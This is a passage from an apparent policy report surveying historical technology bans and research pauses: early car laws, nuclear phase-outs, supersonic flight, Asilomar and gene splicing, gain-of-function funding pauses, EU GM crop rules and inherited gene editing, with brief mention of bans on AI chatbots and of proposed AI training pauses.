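| Sweden: permits for computer files | 25 years | Too many files, and a broader privacy law |
| San Francisco: use by city departments | Since 2019 | Still in force |
| Virginia: police facial recognition | One year | Fear of crime, and lobbying |
| New Orleans: police facial recognition | Less than two years | Fear of crime |
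| EU: prohibited AI practices | Since February 2025 | Still in force, and longer since December 2026 |
| Italy: ChatGPT | 29 days | OpenAI's changes |
| Italy: DeepSeek's chatbot | Since January 2025 | Appears to be still in force |
| South Korea: new DeepSeek downloads | Ten weeks | DeepSeek's changes |
| Several governments: DeepSeek on official devices | Since 2025 | No end date |

The two bans that ended because a supplier changed its product were the shortest. Each applied to a single company that wanted access to the market and could meet the regulator's demands within weeks. Both bans worked as intended, like a moratorium that ends on its planned date.

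The facial recognition bans ended after voters and officials became more afraid of crime than of surveillance, without any change by the suppliers. When New Orleans let its police use facial recognition again in 2022, the city did not require the software to be more accurate or less intrusive than what the council had banned, and some residents still argued that the software was biased. A sharp fall in crime, or a scandal over a wrongful arrest, could shift opinion back.

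Sweden's permits came closest to covering a general purpose technology, since almost every office eventually kept files about people. That also made them unworkable, because a small authority could check the few thousand files the government expected in 1973 but not the tens of thousands that existed by 1990. Regulators who require permits for something everyone uses have to approve most applications without looking at them, as the Swedish board did from the start.

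DeepSeek can publish a privacy notice or appoint a local representative, but it can't stop being subject to Chinese law. The company is unlikely to offer anything that would end the bans on its use on official devices, so these bans may outlast all others aimed at a single product.

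## Have governments banned technologies because they were dangerous?

Most of the privacy bans ended within a few years, but bans on cars, nuclear reactors and supersonic flight, which governments justified mainly by danger, have often lasted for decades. Danger was seldom the whole reason. Many people objected to cars because they raised dust and belonged to the rich, and accidents abroad shifted votes on domestic reactors even though those reactors had not changed.

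### Britain's walking flagman

Britain's Parliament wrote the Locomotive Acts for traction engines, the heavy steam machines that hauled loads and pulled plows, about twenty years before anyone drove a petrol car. The Acts are popularly remembered for forcing early motorists to drive slowly behind a man with a red flag.

The first act, in 1861, limited engines to 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. It also let people who found engines dangerous or annoying ask the government for a Banning Order, which kept them off local roads in the daytime. According to the historian John Agnew, these orders increasingly got in the way of farm work from 1862. Under an order, a plowing engine could not travel by road from one field to the next during the day. The home secretary told a delegation that he felt bound to impose an order whenever the local chief constable confirmed the complaint.

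Engine owners and farmers campaigned against the orders, which led Parliament to pass a new act in 1865. It cut the speed limits to 4 miles an hour, and 2 in towns. Every engine had to have three attendants, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag and signaled the driver to stop if a horse took fright. Some members of Parliament thought the law too lenient. One predicted that narrow roads would not stand the wear, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Several towns soon imposed new local limits, and one let engines move only between 3 and 8 in the morning.

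An 1878 act dropped the flag requirement and moved the walker to 20 yards ahead. It also let counties make their own rules, and some kept the flag.

The acts became a problem for cars because Parliament had defined a locomotive as anything that moved by steam or other mechanical power. The courts applied this definition to every vehicle not propelled by a horse or the rider's legs. According to Hansard, Lord Harris, who introduced the reform bill in the House of Lords in April 1896, complained that even a motor tricycle needed three attendants, one of them 40 yards ahead with a flag. In June the minister Henry Chaplin told the Commons that the distance was 20 yards, also with a flag. *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths*, in *The Irish Times*, describes the red flag for early cars as a myth, and ministers were evidently repeating it while the acts were still in force. The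 real rules still made cars hard to sell, since a car needed a crew of three and could not go faster than a walk.

The 1896 Commons debate, also in Hansard, was mostly about money. County representatives feared that ratepayers would have to pay for road repairs. One Irish member passed on a London cabman's plea to vote against the "blessed autos", and another worried about horse breeding. On the other side, Chaplin said that foreigners held the chief patents and that a British industry could employ many people. Anthony Mundella, who chaired a committee on petroleum, said excessive legislation had also made Britain lag in electricity and the telephone.

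The UK's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted light vehicles from the old rules and set a speed limit of 14 miles an hour, although nobody had shown that cars were safe. Lord Harris admitted that the government was legislating "somewhat in the dark", because the old rules had kept Britain from gaining any experience of light vehicles. Those rules had lasted 31 years, but light cars had existed for only about the last ten.

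### Graubünden votes against the car

Graubünden, a large and thinly populated canton in the Swiss Alps, banned cars from all its roads on 17 August 1900. Its government explained that cars had already endangered mail coaches and other traffic, and that more incidents could end in catastrophe.

This was a reasonable fear on narrow mountain roads full of horses. But Landwehr (2024), in *Graubünden*, also describes a dispute over road upkeep. Villages maintained the gravel and crushed-stone roads, often with unpaid labor, and the first motorists were wealthy visitors who covered the villagers in dust. Many resorts also supported the ban because their guests came for the quiet. Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses* adds that hauliers feared for their livelihoods, and that the canton had invested heavily in the Rhaetian Railway and did not want competition for it.

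The canton's politicians tried to relax the ban several times, and the voters, all of them men, kept stopping them.

| Vote | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 1907 | Open some roads to cars for a fee | Rejected |
| March 1911 | Put a total ban into law and forbid the government to grant permits | Approved |
| March 1920 | Allow cars for certain purposes on chosen roads | Rejected, 14,644 to 6,754 |
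| June 1923 | Open some roads on trial until the end of 1924 | Approved |
| June 1925 | Lift the ban | Approved with 52% |

These are only some of the votes. Landwehr counts nine cantonal votes and one federal vote, while Swissinfo counts ten cantonal votes and says voters refused every relaxation until the final vote. The 1923 trial contradicts that last claim.

Both accounts call the First World War a turning point. Horses were scarce, and in 1918 the federal government let the canton license vehicles to carry food, fuel and other necessities. Only 22 vehicles received permits. In 1919 the first Post Bus route opened, cutting the journey from Reichenau to Flims by 2 hours and 50 minutes. But in March 1920 more than two-thirds of voters rejected a limited opening of the roads. The government then withdrew the wartime permits and allowed only the Post Buses to keep running.

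L. Kofmel of Chur and several others challenged the ban in Switzerland's Federal Court. They argued that no other canton, and no civilized state, still closed its whole territory to cars, and that speed limits or Sunday closures would deal with the nuisance. The court rejected their case in *Urteil vom 1. Oktober 1920* (1920). It considered whether the ban had serious public reasons behind it, rather than a mood or a dislike of novelty, but not whether the ban was necessary. The judges held that dust, fumes and danger to pedestrians and carts were serious reasons, and that it was up to the canton to weigh them against the benefits of cars. They also doubted that the ordinary right to use a road covered a machine so unlike earlier vehicles.

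The trial that voters approved in 1923 may have mattered more than the war. For up to eighteen months, people lived with private cars on some roads, and when the trial expired, the total ban of 1911 came back into force. Less than six months later, a narrow majority of voters lifted it for good. Doctors had been asking for cars so that they could reach remote valleys, and resorts now feared losing guests to places that allowed them. Some claimed that the vote passed only because many farmers were away in the high pastures with their cattle.

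### Prince Edward Island and Bermuda

Prince Edward Island, a farming province on Canada's Atlantic coast, banned cars in March 1908, when the island had seven of them. The vote was almost unanimous. According to Mullally (2003), in *The Machine in the Garden*, members of both parties regarded motoring as "a fad of millionaires and fools", and the opposition complained only that the government had not gone far enough. Stewart (1978), in *The Island Meets the Auto*, asks whether the ban was as absurd as some historians have implied or a logical response to local conditions. The second seems more likely, because farmers took their goods to market behind horses that bolted at the sight of a car, and banning seven cars did the province little harm.

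The ban cost the island more as it grew richer from breeding silver foxes. Businessmen estimated that the island was losing $90,000 in tourist revenue. In 1913 the legislature allowed cars on Mondays, Wednesdays and Thursdays, which kept them off the roads on market days and during Saturday shopping and church. Farmers protested that nobody had consulted them, and the government let each school district vote. Estimates at the time suggested that about 90% of voters wanted the full ban back, but the government never released the official results.

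For several years the rules on cars differed between districts. A district could open its roads if 75% of its residents petitioned for it. Drivers hired horses to tow their cars across districts that still had the ban, and one fox breeder sent his car to Charlottetown by train so that he could drive it there. Mass production made cars affordable for ordinary islanders. In 1917 the legislature tied 14 to 14 on a bill to end the ban everywhere, and the Speaker's vote passed it. The ban was gone by 1919, though some farmers kept blocking roads.

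Bermuda's ban, also from 1908, had much less to do with accidents. A motor bus called the Scarlet Runner had started carrying passengers, and the owners of the livery stables, who competed with it by renting out horses and carriages, complained that it frightened horses and made the roads unsafe. Mark Twain, a frequent visitor, persuaded Woodrow Wilson, the future American president, to circulate a petition against cars, and 111 visitors signed it. *No Motors, Thank You!* reports that the assembly then narrowly passed the ban, and attributes it mainly to the island's image as a quiet refuge for rich Americans.

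Residents who had to get to work were less pleased, because a carriage from St George's to Hamilton, the capital, took at least two hours. Horn (2021), in *Island's 'rapid transit' system went from a troubled start*, reports that the assembly debated the ban every year without reaching a conclusion. Opponents of cars eventually settled on a railway, which would give residents fast transport without upsetting the tourists. The assembly authorized it in 1924, but trouble raising money delayed the first trains until 1931.

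The railway was a poor substitute, and it was losing money by the time the Second World War brought military bases, and their vehicles, to the island. In 1946 the assembly voted 21 to 12 to allow private cars, although nearly 5,000 adults had signed a petition against them, according to Jonathan Bell's history of the island's transport. The new law limited each household to one car. By September 1947 there were 758 cars, according to The Royal Gazette, and the railway closed in 1948.

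Graubünden and Bermuda both lifted their car bans without waiting for cars to become safer. In both places, the people who profited from quiet had been among the ban's strongest supporters. Graubünden's resorts changed sides when they began to lose customers, while Bermuda's ban lasted 38 years partly because visitors kept coming.

### Nuclear power before and after the accidents

Nuclear power has been much safer than its reputation suggests. Coal causes hundreds of times more deaths per unit of electricity, according to estimates that count air pollution as well as accidents, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. Countries that gave up reactors therefore often replaced a small, frightening risk with a larger one that few people noticed. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023) puts the value that such countries gave up at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives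 a year. The ranges are very wide, but even the low end is a large loss from a measure meant to improve safety.

**Austria** rejected nuclear power before any famous nuclear accident. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of voters voted against starting up the country's first nuclear plant, which was already finished at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million.

The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no even if they had nothing against reactors. With a margin that small, his hint could easily have decided the result. He stayed in office and won an absolute majority the next year. Parliament passed the ban into law in December 1978. The accidents at Three Mile Island in March 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 made a reversal much harder, and in 1999 Austria put the ban into its constitution.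 Austria already got most of its electricity from rivers, and it built a coal-fired plant near Zwentendorf to replace it.

**Italy** voted in November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl, on whether to repeal three provisions related to nuclear power: the government's power to impose a site on unwilling local authorities, payments to towns that accepted power plants, and the state utility's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. None of the questions proposed banning reactors, but between 72% and 81% voted for repeal, and the government treated the result as a vote against nuclear power and had closed the last plants by 1990. The plants had supplied less than 5% of Italy's electricity, and Italy replaced them with fossil fuels and imported electricity, much of it from French reactors.

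Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law in 2009 to bring nuclear reactors back to Italy. The tsunami struck Fukushima in March 2011, and in June 94% of voters rejected the plan, on a turnout of 55%. Berlusconi's opponents had another reason to vote, because the same ballot included a question on a law that let him avoid court hearings. A referendum in Italy counts only if more than half the electorate votes, so that question may have helped make the nuclear vote valid.

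**Germany** took longer, and party politics played a larger part. The Greens, a party with roots in the antinuclear movement, entered the national government in 1998. Their coalition agreed with the utilities in 2000 to limit the reactors' remaining output, and put the agreement into law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Within days of the Fukushima accident a few months later, Merkel suspended the oldest reactors. Two weeks after the accident, her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition under a Green premier. In June 2011 parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

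The German reactors had not changed between 2010 and 2011. Germany does not get tsunamis, and in spring 2011 its reactor safety commission reported that its plants were better protected against flooding and power loss than Fukushima had been. Merkel said the accident had changed her view of risks she had considered negligible. This was a reasonable argument, since a disaster in a country as technically capable as Japan is evidence about rare failures everywhere, but the coming state election better explains the speed of the decision.

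Russia cut its gas supplies to Europe in 2022, just as Germany was about to close its last three reactors. In response, Chancellor Olaf Scholz kept them running for three and a half more months, until 15 April 2023. By then most Germans told pollsters that closing them was a mistake. But the utilities had planned for closure for years, and had not ordered new fuel or kept enough staff to continue. The reactors had supplied about 6% of the country's electricity in 2022, down from 22% in 2010, so Germany could manage without them.

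**Belgium** found giving up nuclear power much harder, because reactors made more than half its electricity when a coalition that included Green parties passed the phase-out law in 2003. The law forbade new reactors and limited existing ones to 40 years. Later governments extended three of them to 2025. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided to keep the two newest running for ten more years. On 15 May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Two more reactors still closed that autumn because their owner had not prepared them to continue. Five of the country's seven reactors have now shut down.

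### Where the other nuclear bans stand

Denmark, Switzerland and Taiwan have all limited nuclear power. In 1985, when Denmark had no nuclear plants, its parliament decided to leave nuclear power out of energy planning. In 2017, 58% of Swiss voters approved a law that forbids new reactors but lets existing ones run as long as they are safe.

Taiwan's ban on nuclear power came out of party politics. The Kuomintang built the reactors under martial law, and the Democratic Progressive Party, which grew out of the opposition to that regime, had opposed them from the start. After it won power in 2016, it passed a law requiring the reactors to close by 2025. Voters repealed the deadline in a 2018 referendum, with about 59% in favor, but the government let the reactors' licenses expire anyway, and the last reactor stopped in May 2025. In a referendum that August, 74% of voters supported restarting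 it if the regulator found it safe, but the measure failed because fewer than the required quarter of the electorate voted yes.

| Country | Share of electricity from reactors at the time of the decision | What happened to the reactors | Moves to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | None | The only one never started | None |
| Denmark | None | None to close | Government ordered a study of new reactor types in 2025 |
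| Italy | Under 5% | All closed by 1990 | Cabinet approved a bill to allow new types in October 2025 |
| Taiwan | About an eighth | All closed by May 2025 | State utility began preparing a restart in late 2025 |
| Germany | About 30% | All closed by April 2023 | None by the government |
| Switzerland | About a third | Four still in service | Government proposed lifting the ban on new ones in August 2025 |
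| Belgium | More than half | Five of seven closed | Phase-out law repealed in May 2025 |

None of these countries is building a power reactor in late 2026. Italy and Denmark still have none, and checks on Taiwan's last reactor would delay any restart until at least 2027. In Switzerland, opponents of lifting the ban can force a popular vote by collecting 50,000 signatures.

Bans on nuclear power have held best in countries that had little of it to give up. Austria and Denmark had nothing to switch off, and Italy had very little. Belgium passed the most ambitious law for its size and then spent twenty years making exceptions to it. Seven countries are too few to prove a rule, and Germany is a partial exception, since it gave up a large share of its electricity supply and kept to its decision. It managed this because it spread the closures over two decades and could replace the lost power with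 coal, imported gas and fast-growing wind and solar.

Accidents seem to explain the timing of bans more than the reasons for them. The Fukushima accident led Germany to close its reactors, but Britain and France kept theirs. The countries that acted already had organized opponents of nuclear power, usually inside a party that could win or lose office. The energy crisis of 2022 similarly gave governments a reason to reconsider bans that some of their members had never thought settled.

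### Supersonic flight over land

The American ban on supersonic flight was narrower than any of these. Since April 1973, a federal rule has forbidden civil aircraft to fly faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The rule was meant to stop one side effect, the sonic boom, and supersonic airliners could still fly at full speed over the ocean.

An aircraft that flies faster than sound outruns its own pressure waves, which pile up into a shock that people on the ground hear as a boom. The shock trails behind the plane for as long as it stays supersonic, not just when it passes the speed of sound, so a supersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles would be heard along a strip many miles wide across the whole country.

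The US government measured the harm from sonic booms before it banned civilian supersonic flight over land. For six months in 1964, military jets flew over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed, usually eight times a day, causing 1,253 booms. These cracked plaster and broke windows, and thousands of people complained. By the end, about a quarter of the residents researchers interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. There was little physical danger, but the objections were more than distaste for something new, because many people still disliked the noise after months of living with it.

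The US ban on supersonic passenger flights over land was tolerable because ordinary jets already crossed the country in five or six hours, and few passengers would have paid several times the fare to save three hours. Congress had already stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, partly because of the cost. The ban kept the Anglo-French Concorde off the most valuable overland routes, so it flew mainly across the Atlantic from 1976 until 2003. Concorde probably would have struggled anyway, because it burned a lot of fuel and oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s.

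The rule was flawed because it limited speed, when the harm was noise. It covered quiet supersonic aircraft as well as loud ones, much as Britain's courts had applied a law about steam engines to a motor tricycle. Manufacturers had little reason to design a quiet supersonic plane because they could not sell it for overland routes.

In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound over California without an audible boom reaching the ground, because at the right altitude and speed the atmosphere bends the shock back upward. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the speed rule within 180 days and replace it with a standard based on noise. NASA's experimental X-59, which first flew that October, has a long, thin shape meant to turn the boom into a soft thump. NASA plans to fly it over American towns and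 ask residents what they heard.

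## Have governments paused research until its risks were understood?

When biologists paused gene splicing in 1974, they had much less evidence of harm than American regulators had when they restricted supersonic flight the year before, but the biologists immediately set out to gather more. Their pause lasted seven months, and the rules that replaced it were loosened as the danger seemed smaller. People who want to pause the training of AI models often cite this pause as a precedent. Pauses on dangerous viruses, engineered crops and inherited gene editing have gone differently.

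### The letter of July 1974

Gene splicing joins DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy the combined molecule as they divide. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes might get into E. coli, the most common laboratory bacterium, which also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the genes into E. coli, but he stopped the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

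By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given E. coli a spliced gene for resistance to an antibiotic. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. On 26 July 1974 he and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

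- giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

They asked only for careful thought before anyone put other animal DNA into bacteria, and left the rest of the field alone.

The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signers asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, to test the hazards and write guidelines. They also asked for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

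This pause was voluntary rather than a ban, because no public authority had ordered it and nobody could punish a scientist for ignoring it. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone complied. It probably helped that few laboratories could do the work and that the people asking had invented the method. Cohen, who had developed the most useful plasmid (a small ring of DNA that copies itself in bacteria), sent it only to laboratories that promised not to use it for the risky experiments.

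### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. According to Time's *Doomsday*, 134 scientists attended. A few lawyers and 16 journalists also came. Most participants agreed that the work should resume with safeguards.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) proposed matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk. A minimal-risk experiment needed little more than lab coats and a rule against eating at the bench, while a high-risk one needed air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. The statement also called for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could now splice animal virus DNA, which the letter had asked them to put off, if they used such bacteria under moderate containment. Experiments with DNA from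 highly dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, or cultures of more than 10 liters that might make something harmful remained off limits. The organizers expected to raise or lower all these ratings as they learned more.

On 23 June 1976 the NIH released guidelines based on this scheme, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three grades of weakened bacteria. The NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the guidelines, and other federal agencies adopted them. Members of Congress proposed bills to cover private companies as well, but none became law, so compliance was voluntary for companies.

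The guidelines still made some work very difficult. In 1978 a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert had to go to a British military laboratory to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the work required P4 containment. Genentech, a private company, built its insulin gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not restrict, and cloned it first.

Evidence on the main worry came quickly because researchers could test it. The middle grade of weakened bacteria had to be weak enough that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A small flask can hold 100 billion bacteria, so researchers could check this by counting the roughly 1,000 expected survivors. NIH scientists also ran one of the experiments put off because of the 1974 letter. In a P4 laboratory, they spliced a mouse tumor virus into E. coli, and they reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious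 to mice than the virus itself.

The NIH relaxed the rules in steps. A revision that took effect in January 1979 greatly eased containment requirements for K-12, the standard laboratory strain of E. coli. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements again for many K-12 experiments. About 80% of all studies used that strain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The guidelines were still mandatory for grant holders after another revision in April 1982, but by then they made little difference to most laboratories.

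### The Cambridge moratorium

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the first public authority to stop any gene-splicing research. Harvard planned to build a special laboratory for the work in Cambridge, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research from the city. The council held its first hearing on the day the NIH released its guidelines.

On 7 July 1976 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes it as a "good faith" measure, so it relied on Harvard and MIT to cooperate. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

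The council also gave the question to a board of residents, none of whom had done biology research. Its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician. Cambridge Day reports that they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury. In December they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules, with some additions.

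In February 1977 the council made those recommendations law. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that the vote was unanimous, with even Vellucci in favor. The ordinance required laboratories to write a safety manual, train their workers, and put laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the research. It applied to institutions in the city regardless of who funded their work, so it could cover companies that the NIH could not regulate.

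This moratorium also lasted seven months. It began with a mayor who wanted a permanent ban, but it ended on time because the board had a narrow question to answer and a deadline. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology.

### What Asilomar left out

Berg's group kept biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) explains that the organizers feared causing alarm and justified the choice by citing the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty and sent three scientists to the meeting, but it was planning secret weapons work with the same techniques.

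The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, argues that the Asilomar organizers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting's purpose was to support a decision already made to have the NIH write voluntary rules. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that the meeting's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. The public had no vote at Asilomar, and the journalists were there to report.

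The best defense of the 1975 meeting's focus on safety comes from a lawyer or other layman who took part, in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). Many of the original leaders met again 25 years later and agreed that the meeting had succeeded only because of that focus. This seems right, because experiments could show whether a weakened bacterium survives in the gut, but not whether people should alter living things. A pause that waited for agreement on the second question could not have ended in seven months. The criticism about weapons is also fair, though a discussion would hardly have stopped a government that was ready to break a treaty.

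The scientists faced a political fight despite the narrow agenda. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the pause "a silly emotional response", and by 1977 Berg found the episode "nightmarish and disastrous", according to the magazine Distillations. At a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, more than 300 people discussed many more topics, including biological weapons.

### Viruses made more dangerous

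In 2011 two teams said they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In 2014 federal laboratories had a run of accidents. Staff at one may have breathed in live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room at another.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten of them continue. It was to last until officials had studied the risks and benefits and adopted a policy. Once they had done both, the NIH lifted it in December 2017. A panel then took over reviewing such research, but it examined only a handful of projects.

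The pause ended on schedule, but the study could not settle the main question, which was how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic. Suppose one scientist thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 for each year a laboratory operates, and another thinks it is 1 in a million. The chance of 100 years of operation without an accident is 99% under the first estimate and 99.99% under the second. Such a record would give neither scientist much reason to change their mind, even though their estimates differ a hundredfold.

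The covid pandemic reopened the argument, because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. Officials suspended 40 projects, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated.

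*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaced the earlier rules. It forbids federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more contagious, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and bringing back an extinct agent. The policy also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Research that could produce one of the outcomes, but isn't likely to, needs approval from an independent panel.

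| | Pause of 2014 | Order of 2025 and policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Three kinds of virus | Any biological agent, including toxins |
| Projects stopped at first | 21 | 40 |
| Ends when | Officials finish a study and adopt a policy | Agencies issue guidance and set up a panel, but the prohibition remains |
| Penalty | No federal money for the work | Loss of current grants and up to five years without new ones |
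| Private research | Not covered | Not covered without a new law |

The suspension continues until the guidance and the panel are in place. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to write the guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer laboratories instead of prohibiting the work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

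The pause began with research on three kinds of virus and has become a permanent refusal to fund a much broader category. The change came because people worried more about the risk after the pandemic, not because of a new experiment. A president who shared that worry could act without Congress because the government already funded the research.

### Engineered crops in the European Union

After October 1998, EU governments stopped approving genetically modified crops without passing a law to halt approvals. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling the products and tracing where they came from. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and in May 2004 the European Commission approved a modified sweet corn for sale as food.

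The United States, Canada and Argentina, which exported modified crops, had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel found that the EU had run a general halt from 1999 to 2003 and had caused "undue delay" in its decisions. It also found that bans in six member countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe, and its ruling could not require anyone to plant them. The halt had officially ended before the ruling.

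European farmers still grow only one genetically modified crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, and they grow it mostly in Spain. The halt lasted in practice partly because ending it required labels on modified food. Labels tell shoppers which products to avoid but provide no evidence about safety. Supermarkets did not want to sell food with a label that frightened people, so the labels made the crops harder to sell.

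The voting rules also helped delay approvals. Approving a crop required a large majority of governments, and there was usually no such majority for or against it. The decision then fell to the Commission, which was reluctant to overrule national governments.

Shoppers had little reason to oppose the halt. The first modified crops resisted weedkillers or insects, which helped farmers and seed companies, and they arrived just after the mad cow scandal had damaged trust in food regulators. Shoppers were more willing to buy modified food when they saw a benefit. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labeled paste made from modified tomatoes for less than the ordinary kind, and it sold well until the controversy grew a few years later. The halt also cost farmers little, because they could still plant ordinary seeds and feed their animals imported modified soy.

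In 2015 the EU let each country forbid the planting of approved genetically modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. Seventeen countries did so throughout their territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom did so in parts of theirs. This made the halt harder to end, because new safety evidence no longer gave a government any reason to lift its ban.

Gene editing forced the question open again. Editing can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding anything from another species, but in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the old rules. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a new regulation for plants that breeders make by editing or by adding genes from related plants. It splits them into two categories, as Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes:

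- Plants with a small number of changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced will count as conventional plants once officials have verified them. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make insecticides can't enter this category.
- Plants with larger changes will still need a risk assessment and an authorization.

The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission says the old rules will apply until 17 July 2028. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that organic farmers still can't use the edited plants and that the EU has no similar route for edited animals or microbes. Critics in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

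Parliament insisted on excluding weedkiller tolerance and built-in insecticides, the traits that made the first crops unpopular, which shows how little the old argument has changed. Supporters give the examples of low-gluten wheat and disease-resistant potatoes. Crops with genes from unrelated species remain under the old rules, even though farmers elsewhere have grown them for thirty years.

### Inherited gene editing

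Doctors already edit genes in patients' cells, and the patients' children don't inherit those changes. But if an embryo, egg or sperm is edited and used to start a pregnancy, the child's descendants may inherit the change. By 2021, 75 countries prohibited this use of gene editing, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021).

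The best-known breach came in China. On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade this but carried no criminal penalty, so in 2019 a court convicted him of practicing medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China then added a ban on implanting edited embryos to its criminal code, which BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* calls a retrospective justification for jailing him.

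The breach made the ban stronger. Scientists condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously, and other governments saw that guidelines alone would not stop a determined researcher. Japan had also relied on guidelines without penalties, but on 17 July 2026 its parliament made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison (Jiji Press, *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*). A government panel had argued that nobody could yet assess the risks properly and that unexpected effects might pass to later generations.

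South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable genome editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected. It began a public consultation in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

The ban has been easy to keep partly because few people need what it forbids. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one, and a growing number of diseases respond to gene editing in the patient's own body. The ban has "largely held" in the sense that the only publicly confirmed gene-edited children are the three from He's experiment, the third born in 2019, but there may have been secret breaches.

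### Why some pauses ended on evidence

The gene-splicing pause had advantages that the others lacked. A few laboratories did nearly all the work, one agency paid for most of it, and the letter set a condition that experiments could meet. It was also lucky that the organisms turned out to be much less dangerous than people feared. If they had been dangerous, the same process should have led to a longer halt, which would also have been a success.

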